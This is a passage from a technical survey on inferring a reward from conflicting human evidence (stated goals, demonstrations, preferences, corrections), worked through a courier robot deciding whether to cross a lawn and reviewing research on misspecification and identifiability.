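They began with a stated reward that weighted all three equally. It produced the right motions in two training environments, but so did many other rewards, and some of those brought the arm too close to the person or the table in two other environments. Next, the robot proposed an inefficient motion that stayed too close to the table, and the person supplied a better one. This eliminated rewards that gave up a lot of efficiency to stay near the table. Finally, the person compared two motions and preferred the more efficient one. Every remaining reward produced the right motion in all four environments.

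The example shows that a demonstration-like correction can fill in what a stated reward left unspecified. It doesn't show what happens when the two disagree, because the researchers derived all three pieces of evidence from one reward they had chosen beforehand.

The version of the method they used couldn't have handled a disagreement anyway. To keep the calculation simple, they let β grow without limit, which assumes people never make mistakes. Each choice then becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option must score at least as well as every other. For the courier, an instruction tested on this site would require route A to score at least as well as B, and the worker's walk would require the opposite. Together, these constraints would rule out both T and L and leave only a reward that scored the two routes equally.

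### Demonstrations followed by questions

Most work on combining types of evidence uses demonstrations and *preferences*, which are answers to questions about which of two trajectories is better. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) uses demonstrations to form a rough posterior, which then serves as the prior for a series of questions. In simulation, a method without demonstrations needed 30 questions on a driving task, 35 on a lunar lander and 20 on a robot arm to match the accuracy that the combined method reached with one demonstration and 10 questions.

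More demonstrations didn't always help. On the robot arm, three gave worse results than one because good demonstrations were harder to produce. The extra ones concentrated the prior further from the true reward, so the later answers had more error to correct.

Palan and colleagues also had 15 people train a real robot arm, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. Participants significantly preferred the robot trained with questions. Many had struggled to steer the arm, and the robot that learned only from demonstrations sometimes put so much weight on avoiding an obstacle that it never reached for its goal. A demonstration can therefore differ from what the person giving it wants simply because the controls are awkward.

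Bıyık and colleagues proved that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as asking the questions first. Multiplying the likelihoods in either order gives the same posterior, so any advantage comes from using the demonstrations to choose better questions.

How much each kind of evidence reveals also depends on where people give it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of feedback from an error-free teacher. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most rewards. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because a demonstration shows only that one trajectory beats its alternatives, while comparisons can rank all of them. The paper also proves that even unlimited feedback of every kind can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from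 one environment. In the courier example, walks round this lawn cannot distinguish a lawn penalty of 3 from one of 50, but evidence from a site where the detour takes ten minutes could.

### The decision to demonstrate

When people can choose how to give feedback, their choice is also evidence about what they want. Jeon and colleagues call this *meta-choice* and model it in two stages. The person first chooses a type of feedback, such as a correction or the off switch, and then a particular option within that type. In the first stage, they represent each type by the mix of robot behaviour that the person would cause by using it.

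Suppose the worker can either press a button marked "fastest delivery", which confirms the dispatcher's goal and sends the robot along route A, or demonstrate a route. Under T, pressing the button is worth −4, and demonstrating is worth −4.24 on average because the worker would sometimes take the wrong route. Under L, the button is worth −9 and demonstrating is worth −6.14. If β = 1 for this decision too, the worker would demonstrate with probability 0.44 under T and 0.95 under L, so the decision to demonstrate favours L by 2.1 to 1. The decision and the walk together favour L by 17 to 1. If the dispatcher tested the goal on this site, counting the decision as well as the walk raises the probability of L from 0.30 to 0.48, which is enough to send the robot round.

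If the worker could restate the goal in full, with or without a penalty for the lawn, restating and demonstrating would lead to the same behaviour, and the choice between them would not be evidence about the goal. So choosing to demonstrate is evidence against the stated goal only when restating that goal would have been a worse way to get the right behaviour. The worker may also have demonstrated because nobody gave them access to the goal, or because walking was less effort than typing.

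Jeon and colleagues tested meta-choice in a grid world with lava, where a simulated person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. When every available correction led through lava, the robot learned more about lava from being switched off than it would have if the person couldn't make corrections. When the person had a good correction available and used it instead of the switch, the robot learned that reaching the goal mattered. Robots that took the choice of feedback into account performed better in new environments, and the advantage grew with the person's β for that choice.

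The benefit depends on people choosing their type of feedback this way. When the simulated person picked the type at random but the robot assumed a considered choice, the robot's posterior was far off and it performed worse. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to drop the assumption for people who are poor at choosing. They also limit the assumption to behaviour meant to communicate with the robot, so it wouldn't apply to a worker who happened to be carrying a parcel that way.

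### Interpreting words through behaviour

A product of separate likelihoods interprets each piece of evidence alone. Sometimes a sentence makes sense only next to what the speaker is doing. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, consider a driver who nudges the steering wheel of a semi-autonomous car and says "Stay away!" The nudge could be about traffic cones, a puddle or the choice of lane. Their method avoids the independence assumption by using

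P(nudge and sentence | reward) = P(nudge | reward) × P(sentence | nudge, reward)

which is true of any two events. A language model reads the sentence together with the effect of the nudge, and estimates which features the driver means, how far their weights should move and how confident it is. The less confident it is, the more the nudge counts. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, this reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70 percent compared with using nudges alone or combining them with language by simpler rules.

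*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations to clarify vague instructions. It gives a language model the instruction, a demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asks for a clearer instruction that would explain why the two paths differ. If the robot arm took a detour around a laptop, "stay away" becomes "stay away from the laptop". The full method, which also trains the reward function to ignore irrelevant details, performed up to 15 percent better than earlier methods while using up to 4.7 times less data.

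The courier robot could make the same comparison, since route A is the shortest path and the lawn is the obvious reason to avoid it. But "minimise delivery time" isn't vague, and a clearer wording would only confirm route A, so the robot would have to overrule the instruction rather than clarify it. Language and demonstrations are more compatible in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), where language determines which features the reward contains and demonstrations determine the trade-offs between them. "Mind the grass" would add the lawn as a feature, and the demonstrated walks would show how much it matters.

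### Joint inference at scale

Most real tasks have too many options and possible rewards for an exact calculation. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) approximate the posterior with a neural network that estimates the reward for each state and action, and how uncertain that estimate is. They train the network on demonstrations, preferences, ratings and moments when a supervisor stopped the machine, so as to make all of this feedback probable at once. Training adds the logarithms of the likelihoods, which is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so nobody has to weight each kind of feedback by hand. A second network estimates the long-run value of each action, which avoids solving a planning problem for every candidate reward.

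They tested the method on six simulated tasks, scored on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly what a machine achieves when it learns from the true reward. With all four kinds of feedback, the method scored between 93.5 and 100. Learning a separate reward from each kind and averaging them did worse on all four tasks where they compared the two, with scores as low as 47. On small grid worlds, the method took about 5 seconds, versus about 155 for a standard sampling method, and performed about as well or better.

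Some of this gain came from having more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues kept the total fixed, the full mixture scored 46 to 62 on the three grid worlds, while the best pair of feedback types on each scored 76 to 99. Mixing kinds of evidence helps if each kind is informative for the task. Otherwise, the less informative kinds take the place of more useful feedback.

In their closest test to a contradiction, they corrupted one kind of feedback without telling the machine. On two of the grid worlds, the full mixture kept at least 90 percent of its performance when the preferences, ratings or stops were corrupted. Corrupting the demonstrations reduced it to between 38 and 50 percent, about as bad as corrupting everything. The demonstrator behaved almost at random, with a β of 0.1, while the machine assumed a β of 10. In the courier example, a walk round the lawn by someone with a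 β of 0.1 favours L by 1.3 to 1, but a robot that assumed a β of 10 would treat it as favouring L by nearly 500 million to 1, which no instruction from the dispatcher could outweigh.

Still, this was noise, not disagreement. Baur and colleagues simulated all the feedback from one true reward, so no source consistently pointed towards a different goal. Also, none of the four kinds of feedback was a stated goal.

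*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, a method that addresses the impossibly large choice set of a demonstration. It assumes only that the demonstration is better than the trajectories the machine itself has produced, not that the person compared it with everything they could have done. If the courier had driven across the lawn ten times, LEOPARD would rank the worker's walk above those ten drives. The method can also learn from examples of what not to do and from rankings of demonstrations.

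On four simulated tasks, LEOPARD outperformed both the usual procedure of learning from demonstrations and then from preferences, and a more recent method that uses both. The best combination of feedback varied by task. Demonstrations alone worked best on two tasks, demonstrations with preferences on one, and all the types of feedback together on the other. Brown and colleagues also generated all the feedback from one true reward, so they didn't test contradictory goals either.

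The LEOPARD paper sketches how the method could include a stated reward, by ranking the machine's own trajectories according to it. For the courier, this would rank route A above route B wherever the dispatcher had tested the instruction. This ranking would discard the information about the design environment, which accounted for the difference between 0.89 and 0.30 above.

LEOPARD's training loss, which measures how badly the learned reward fits the feedback, could help to detect contradictions. Brown and colleagues proved that if the loss falls below log 2 (about 0.69), the reward agrees with every ranking people gave. No reward can rank A above B and also B above A, so contradictory rankings prevent the loss from falling below log 2. A loss that stays high is therefore a possible sign of conflict, although too little training would also leave it high.

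## What counts as a conflict

By the dispatcher's instruction, walking round the lawn wastes two minutes. Whether the walk also conflicts with the instruction depends on how surprising it is. A demonstration *conflicts* with a stated goal when it is improbable given that goal, once the robot has allowed for the design environment. To find this probability, the robot works out what the stated goal implies about the intended reward and predicts the demonstration from that:

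P(demonstration | stated goal) = sum over candidate rewards of P(demonstration | reward) × P(reward | stated goal)

With β = 1, the worker takes route B with probability 0.119 under T and 0.953 under L. If the dispatcher tested the instruction only on streets without lawns, T and L remain equally probable, so the probability of the walk is 0.5 × 0.119 + 0.5 × 0.953 = 0.54. If the dispatcher tested it on this site, the probability of T is 0.949, and the probability of the walk is 0.949 × 0.119 + 0.051 × 0.953 = 0.16. The walk therefore conflicts with the instruction in the second case but hardly at all in the first.

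Conflict is a matter of degree, and a probability of 0.16 is only mildly surprising. The probability of seeing two walks in a row is 0.06 if the dispatcher tested here and 0.46 if the tests included no lawn.

For a demonstration to contradict the instruction, its probability has to be low compared with that of the other demonstrations the person could have given. If the worker could choose among a thousand equally quick routes, each would have a probability of only 0.001, but none would contradict the instruction.

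### Four look-alikes

A stated goal may not cover what the person demonstrates. If the dispatcher has tested only on streets without lawns, the walk fills a gap in the instruction and hardly conflicts with it, though the goal may still be misspecified. One walk is then enough to send the robot round the lawn. If the dispatcher has tested on this site, the instruction is better evidence for T, so the conflict is sharper and one walk is not enough.

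In a tie, the goal covers both behaviours and permits either. If two streets each take five minutes and the dispatcher had both in mind, a worker who takes the left-hand street does not contradict the goal.

Two rewards can also have different numbers but lead to the same behaviour, as lawn penalties of five and eight minutes do on this site. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups equivalent rewards into classes, then examines when a robot with a wrong model of human behaviour will still learn a reward in the right class. This test is all or nothing, so it doesn't distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a wildly wrong one.

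Finally, a good demonstration can contain ordinary noise. Suppose a worker on a street without a lawn stops for half a minute to tie a shoelace. If β = 1 and the only options are to stop or keep going, stopping has a probability of 0.38 under both T and L, so it is not evidence against the goal.

### Three measures

The simplest measure of conflict is how much less stated reward the demonstration earns than the best available behaviour. For the courier this loss is two minutes, wherever the dispatcher tested the instruction. The loss also doesn't depend on how precise the worker is. If only time mattered, a worker with β = 0.1 would still lose two minutes almost half the time, while a worker with β = 5 would do so about once in 22,000 deliveries. The loss can also be zero when something is plainly missing from the goal. If ten workers in turn all chose the left-hand of two equally quick streets,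 none of them would lose any time, but the chance of all ten choosing the same street would be about 1 in 500 if only time mattered.

A *predictive check* measures how surprising the demonstration is given the statement. This calculation gave 0.54 and 0.16. It accounts for the design environment and the worker's β, but its result is only as reliable as the robot's assumptions about them. It also can't show whether the dispatcher or the worker made the mistake.

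The robot can also check whether any of its candidate rewards explains the demonstration well. L gives the walk a probability of 0.95, so this measure shows no problem, even if the instruction has made L very improbable. The measure can detect a different problem, where the robot has no suitable candidate. The table also includes a case where the robot has no feature for lawns and T is its only candidate.

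| Case | Minutes lost by the stated reward | Probability of the walk given the instruction | Highest probability under any candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher tested without a lawn | 2 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Dispatcher tested on this site | 2 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| T is the only candidate | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The predictive check gives similar results for the last two cases, but they need different remedies. On this site, the robot needs to decide whether to believe the instruction or the walk. When T is its only candidate, the robot needs another one.

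### Tests for prior-data conflict

Statisticians make the same distinction. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, use the term *prior-data conflict* for cases where the prior puts most of its probability on values that make the observed data surprising, although the model contains other values that do not. If the data are surprising for every value in the model, the model has failed. In the courier example, the prior is what the robot believes after hearing the instruction, and the data are the worker's walk.

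Evans and Moshonov check the model first, because testing a prior makes no sense if the model is wrong. More data will eventually outweigh a bad prior, but it won't fix a bad model. A few more walks would convince a robot that had given L a probability of 5 percent, whereas a robot without a lawn feature could learn nothing about grass even from a thousand walks.

The test uses a *P-value*, the total probability, under the prior, of all outcomes no more probable than the observed one. In one example, the prior for a success rate puts most of its probability below one half. Ten trials with a true rate of 0.9 produced nine successes and a P-value of about 0.0001, which is clear evidence of a conflict. Ten trials with a true rate of 0.25 produced one success and a P-value of 0.74. With a uniform prior, the P-value here is always 1, so no data could conflict with that prior. For the courier,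 the P-value of the walk is 0.16 if the dispatcher tested here and 1 if the dispatcher tested without a lawn, because route B is then the more probable route.

The test uses only the part of the data that is relevant to the unknown quantity. Seeing the worker walk the whole way backwards would be surprising, but if this changed neither the time nor the route, it would not be evidence against the instruction.

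Evans and Moshonov warn that changing a prior just to remove a conflict is hard to justify. They prefer to collect more data, or to repeat the analysis with an uninformative prior to check whether the conflict matters. After one walk, a robot that believes the dispatcher tested here crosses the lawn, while one that ignores the instruction goes round, so the conflict matters. After two walks, both robots go round, so the conflict no longer affects the route, even though the evidence is more surprising.

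Calling the instruction the prior and the walk the data is somewhat arbitrary, since both are evidence about the same reward. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013) treat two sources symmetrically in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*. They make two copies of the unknown quantity, estimate each from one source alone, and test whether the estimates agree. They used this method to look for inconsistencies among the data behind estimates of HIV prevalence and influenza severity. For the courier, it means comparing the probability of L from the instruction alone (0.05 if the dispatcher tested here) with the probability from the walk alone (0.89).

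Keeping the sources apart also avoids using the same data twice. A robot that learned from the walk before checking whether it was surprising would calculate a probability of 0.37 instead of 0.16, because it would already have partly adjusted its beliefs to fit the walk. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) reports that these overly lenient checks are still the most widely used way to assess Bayesian models.

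### Learning less from what no candidate explains

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) built a robot that measures how well its candidate objectives explain a person's actions, and learns less when none explains them well. The robot's arm carries a cup while a person pushes the arm to correct its path. Suppose the person wants the arm further from their body, but the robot has no feature for that distance. If the push also happens to bring the cup nearer the table, a robot without this check would conclude that the person wants the cup low.

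The robot therefore asks whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change it observed. Someone who wants the cup lower will push straight down. If they pushed mostly sideways, a much gentler downward push would have lowered the cup just as far, so they probably wanted something else. The estimate is

β̂ = k / [2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features in the same way, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and the double bars denote the size of a push. If k is 7 and the squared size of the actual push is 10, β̂ is 3.5 when the squared size of the smallest equivalent push is 9, and 0.44 when it is 2. The rationality coefficient here measures how well the robot's candidates account for the person's behaviour, and the researchers later named it *situational confidence*.

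The robot uses β̂ to estimate p, the probability that the push was about a feature it knows. For this it relies on earlier pushes for which the researchers knew what people had been trying to correct. It then updates its weights, which here measure costs:

new weights = old weights − α × p × (features after the push − features before)

The constant α sets the size of the learning step. When p is 1, the robot learns as usual, and when p is 0, its weights stay the same.

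To test the estimate β̂, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The researchers then varied which features the robot knew when it interpreted the recorded pushes. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and close to 0 when it didn't. Pushes meant to correct an unknown feature also noticeably changed features the robot did know, so learning from every push would have taught it things nobody intended to teach.

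Another 12 people then corrected the arm while it was learning. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. In the tasks where it lacked the feature, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that always learned in full (p = 0.001). There was no significant difference when the feature was present (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but their answers about how well it completed or understood the task didn't differ significantly. Estimating β reduced how much the robot learned wrongly, but it still couldn't learn to hold the cup upright without a feature for the cup's angle.

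Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the method to complete demonstrations. The robot considers 19 combinations of weights on efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop, each with nine possible values of β from 0.01 to 100. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every combination, the robot can either ask for clarification or discard the demonstration. Twelve people guided the arm from a cupboard to a table in four situations:

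| What the person was demonstrating | Result |
|---|---|
| Avoiding the laptop, a known feature | Ten of the 12 demonstrations led to the right weights with high confidence |
| Keeping the cup away from their body, an unknown feature | Low confidence in every candidate |
| The same unknown feature from a different starting position | Some demonstrations also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the laptop was the reason |
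| Staying close to the table, a known feature that is hard to demonstrate | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 together |

The last two results are exceptions to the method's premise that high confidence goes with a suitable set of candidates. In the third situation, a known feature happened to explain behaviour that had another cause. In the fourth, the demonstrations were noisy, as most people lowered the cup gradually while the best path by the robot's measure drops straight to the table. Combining all 12 demonstrations helped in both cases. It lowered the robot's confidence in the laptop explanation in the third and revealed the preference for staying near the table in the fourth.

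Bobu and colleagues expect the problem of wrong explanations to get worse as the set of candidates gets richer, because some candidate will nearly always fit a single demonstration. They also point out that low confidence could mean either that the robot lacks the right reward or that it has the wrong model of how people choose.

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) gives another test for a missing candidate. If the right weights lie outside the range the robot considers, its estimate ends up at the edge of that range. Suppose the courier robot could consider only lawn penalties between zero and one minute. Repeated walks round the lawn would push its estimate towards one minute, which would suggest that the true penalty is higher. The test wouldn't help a robot that has no lawn feature.

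### When the unexplained input is the informative one

Lowering β makes the robot give the demonstration less weight, and setting it to zero makes the robot ignore the demonstration entirely. This is sensible if the person slipped, but the robot also discounts the demonstration when the person was careful and the robot's model lacked the feature they cared about.

Suppose again that a courier robot's only candidate is T. A worker goes round the lawn, which is the slower route, so the best-fitting value of β is zero. If the worker does this ten times, the best fit is still zero, and the robot treats the worker as choosing at random. But a random chooser would take the slower route all ten times only about once in a thousand attempts. By fitting such a low β, the robot misses how consistent the worker is and learns nothing from the ten walks, which are its best evidence that its goal leaves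 something out.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) have a robot ask for help when it has low confidence that its known features explain a person's push. The person teaches it the missing feature by moving its arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, such as from directly above a laptop to a safe distance away. The robot then learns from the original push using the new feature. In tests with one missing feature, this gave more accurate rewards than learning a reward directly from demonstrations. When twelve people taught features in a simulator, the errors in those features were much closer to those of expert-taught features than to those of random, untrained ones. The researchers didn't compare the method with discarding the push, so the results don't measure how much discarding loses.

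A single β also discounts the whole demonstration, although the person may have attended carefully to some features and neglected others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β. If people keep a cup upright in every demonstration but pass a laptop at widely varying distances, they probably controlled the angle and not the distance. The demonstrations can't show whether they were indifferent to the laptop or just inattentive, so the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, the learned reward improved slightly when the robot did this and got slightly worse when it asked without explaining why.

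*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, presents a method that discards only what the demonstrations implied about the neglected features, then asks people to compare trajectories that differ in those features. In simulation, the method's results after five questions were on average 13 percent better than those of a standard method that kept all the evidence from the demonstrations. But the robot sometimes mistook a carefully demonstrated feature for a neglected one. It then discarded good evidence and at first did worse than a robot with the correct diagnosis, until people's answers replaced the lost evidence.

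## What else could explain the contradiction

So far, the courier robot has had only two explanations for why a worker walks round the lawn. Either the worker cares about the lawn (L), or they care only about time (T) and made a random mistake. But a worker who fully agrees with "minimise delivery time" might take route B for several other reasons, some of which would lead to the same walk every day.

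### Slips, lack of skill and false beliefs

The Boltzmann rule already allows for slips. With β = 1, a worker who wants only speed still takes the detour, route B, 12 percent of the time. That worker will probably cross the lawn on the next delivery, so if the detour doesn't recur, it was probably a slip.

Errors caused by lack of skill do recur. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had 10 people play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A robot that assumed they were skilled would infer that they were aiming for a pad nearer the middle of the screen.

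The courier robot can check a worker's skill on streets without lawns, where T and L recommend the same route. If the worker often takes the slower street there, the walk round the lawn is weak evidence for L. If the worker takes the quicker street 88 percent of the time when it saves one minute, β is about 2, and a single walk round the lawn favours L by 55 to 1. The robot can also check whether the detour disappears with practice. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that model people's mistakes assume that a person's policy stays fixed, so they can't use this evidence.

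A skilled worker who wants speed may also go round every time because they wrongly believe the lawn is closed. The simplest test is to tell them it is open and see whether they switch. Another is to watch on a day when roadworks make going round ten minutes slower than crossing, instead of two. If crossing the lawn is only as bad as five minutes of delay, a worker who wants L would then cross more than 99 percent of the time, while a worker who believes the lawn is closed would still go round. This test is less conclusive than telling them, because a worker who thought crossing was as bad as an hour's delay would also still go round.

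Some methods try to infer people's beliefs along with the reward. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) mentions one by Gong and Zhang (2020), which estimates both what people want and how they think the world responds to their actions.

A person's short-sightedness can mislead a robot in the same way. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a person who looks only a few steps ahead and goes to a nearby reward because they don't see a better one further off. A robot that assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of people's irrationality hurt the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

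### Options the worker did not have

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A cheaper packet holds more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

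The worker might also have been pushing a handcart that can't cross grass. Route B would then have been the only option, so its probability would be 1 under both T and L, and the walk would not be evidence for either. A robot that thinks the worker could have taken route A will count the walk as 8 to 1 in favour of L. It could test whether the cart determined the route by watching the same worker deliver something without it.

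Freedman and colleagues simulated people giving demonstrations in grid worlds with lava, while the robot had a wrong idea of which demonstrations the person could have given. They measured the reward this cost, compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Each row of the table averages 24 trials:

| Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's mistake about the choice set | Average reward lost |
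|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

A negative loss means that the mistake happened to help. The median loss was zero in every row, so most of the harm came from a few very bad trials, the worst of which had a loss of 24.7. When the person can choose the best option, they choose it whichever list is right. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected loss is then zero, as long as the robot is equally likely to have the longer or the shorter list.

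The last row is so much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. The robot then infers the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, a person who dislikes both lava and long paths can choose between only two paths, both bad, and picks the slightly better one. The robot compares this path with shorter ones that cross less lava and concludes that the person wanted a long path through lava.

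Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set, since leaving out real options makes this reversal likely. The handcart case is an exception. The worker had only one option, which is already on the robot's list and is the worst there by T, so adding more routes wouldn't correct the mistake.

In a more realistic experiment, the simulated person assumed, as people ordinarily do, that a path should end at the goal. One path avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal, so the person never considered it and demonstrated a long path through lava. The robot treated the lava-free path as one the person had rejected, and lost 0.67 in reward.

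### A detour made in order to teach

People behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) report two experiments, first presented in 2016, each with 60 people recruited online. In the first, participants moved through a grid to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner could work out the goal from watching them. For two of the goals, participants who were showing a partner their goal entered from the side that made it clearest 1.8 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.1 times for those just doing the task. Those showing also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the researchers' model hadn't predicted.

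In the second experiment, some colours of tile were safe and others cost points. People doing the task took the shortest safe route, while people demonstrating it went out of their way to step on safe colours and sometimes walked in loops where two safe colours met. These loops are mistakes if judged by efficiency, but a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the rewards better from the people who were demonstrating.

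The model behind these experiments assumes that a teacher prefers demonstrations that would make an observer believe the right reward:

P(demonstration | reward, teaching) ∝ P(reward | demonstration)^α

Here α measures how hard the teacher tries to be clear, and the probability on the right is what an observer would infer from someone simply doing the task. If the worker is teaching the robot whether lawns matter, and α = 1, walking round favours L by 9 to 1, slightly more than the 8 to 1 for an ordinary delivery. So the wish to teach doesn't by itself make the walk weaker evidence for L.

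Teaching does explain the contradiction if the worker was demonstrating something other than avoiding the lawn. The worker may have gone around it to show the robot a ramp by the side entrance, and would cross it on a normal day. The robot should therefore look at deliveries the worker made when they weren't teaching.

### Missing features and other wishes

The lawn may have been wet. If the robot has no feature for wet grass, L explains the walk well, so the check for low situational confidence wouldn't detect the missing feature. In this case the instruction really is incomplete, but L is the wrong correction because it would make the robot avoid dry lawns too. Watching the worker on a dry day would show whether the worker avoids all lawns or only wet ones.

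The worker may also want something the dispatcher doesn't. Perhaps they have hay fever, or look after the lawn in their spare time. Observing more of this worker's walks can't separate the worker's wishes from the dispatcher's, but asking the dispatcher to choose between the two routes can. As Hong and colleagues note, reward learning in general doesn't specify whose reward the machine should learn.

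Finally, the dispatcher may have changed their mind. If they tested the instruction in March and had the lawn reseeded in April, "minimise time" was right when they gave it but is wrong now. The robot can compare the dates of the instruction and the walk, or ask the dispatcher to confirm the instruction today. In that case, it would be a mistake to treat the instruction and the walk as evidence about one fixed reward, because the reward changed between them.

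### The identification problem

All these tests rely on assumptions about people. When the worker switches to route A on hearing that the lawn is open, we conclude that they wanted speed all along, which assumes that they understood the news and acted sensibly on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that we can't infer such assumptions from observed behaviour alone.

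They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour:

policy = planner(reward)

The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help. Even so, for every policy and every reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. If the worker is irrational in the right way, everything they do is compatible with loving lawns, hating lawns or being passionate about stamps.

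This ambiguity is worse than not knowing whether the lawn penalty is 3 or 50, which a site with a longer detour could resolve. It can also lead to high regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result showing that, whatever the machine does, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the largest regret possible.

A natural reply is that most of these explanations are absurdly complicated, and that a machine should prefer simple ones. But some very simple explanations are also useless:

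- The worker wants nothing at all, and just happens to behave this way.
- The worker wants only to behave exactly this way, and does so perfectly.
- The worker wants to avoid behaving this way, and gets every decision wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any program that describes the true pair can also compute the person's behaviour, and a few more lines turn that behaviour into one of the three explanations above. So none of the three can be much longer than the shortest explanation available.

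We also can't use simplicity to tell whether a reward has the right sign. For any planner and reward, there is an opposite pair in which the person wants the opposite but always plans against what they want. This pair produces the same behaviour and takes about as long to describe. In the courier example, suppose the robot thinks the worker is equally likely to have β = 1 or β = −1, where a negative β means preferring worse routes. The probability of route B is 0.5 under both T and L, so one walk gives no evidence for either.

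Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than the useless ones. It would have to include details such as how much an irrelevant number, like the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what they will pay for wine, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is the weakest step in their argument. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. The laws of physics, for example, may be the shortest description of what happens in the world, even though they also determine what would happen in other circumstances. If so, a preference for simplicity might rule out the useless explanations by a small margin, but the opposite pair would remain a problem.

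Merker and colleagues encountered a small version of this problem. Their robot couldn't distinguish indifference to a laptop from inattention to it, because in their model only the product of a feature's weight and its β affects behaviour, so a zero in either has the same effect.

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. These are beliefs about which wishes are plausible and what counts as acting sensibly. The Boltzmann rule with a positive β is one such assumption.

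### What a statement adds

The theorem still applies even though the courier robot has been told what the dispatcher wants instead of only watching people, because speaking is also behaviour. A dispatcher who says "minimise time" might want speed and say so honestly, or might want delays and always say the opposite of what they want. The robot has to assume something about how people's words relate to their wishes, such as that people are usually sincere and roughly competent at describing what they want.

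This modest assumption makes it unlikely that the dispatcher wants nothing, or wants slow deliveries. It can also help the robot learn how people plan. When someone has said what they want and nobody disputes it, the robot can compare their behaviour with their stated goal to estimate how often they make mistakes, then use this estimate in other cases.

But the robot can't estimate the worker's competence from the delivery that caused the conflict. If it takes T as given, the best-fitting β for the walks round the lawn is again zero, and the robot will ignore those walks. It has to use deliveries where the disputed part of the goal makes no difference, such as those on streets without lawns.

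Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons not to rely entirely on what people say about their own wishes and mistakes. Changing the order of survey questions can change what people say they value. Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked people about a well-known puzzle of rational choice. The respondents disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People are also unaware of some of their own biases.

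A statement may also leave open what the person believed. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he is betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he does. These opposite wishes lead to the same action because the beliefs differ too. Watching Alice play a hand when she knew Bob's cards would show which she wants, for the same reason that it helps to tell the worker that the lawn is open.

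### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of people will be exactly right, and Hong and colleagues proved that even a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Their result applies to tasks where actions can vary continuously. For any set of demonstrations and any model of the person, there is another model, as close to the first as you like, that makes the observed actions the most probable ones but implies a very different reward. The squared error in the reward's weights is then more than half the largest possible.

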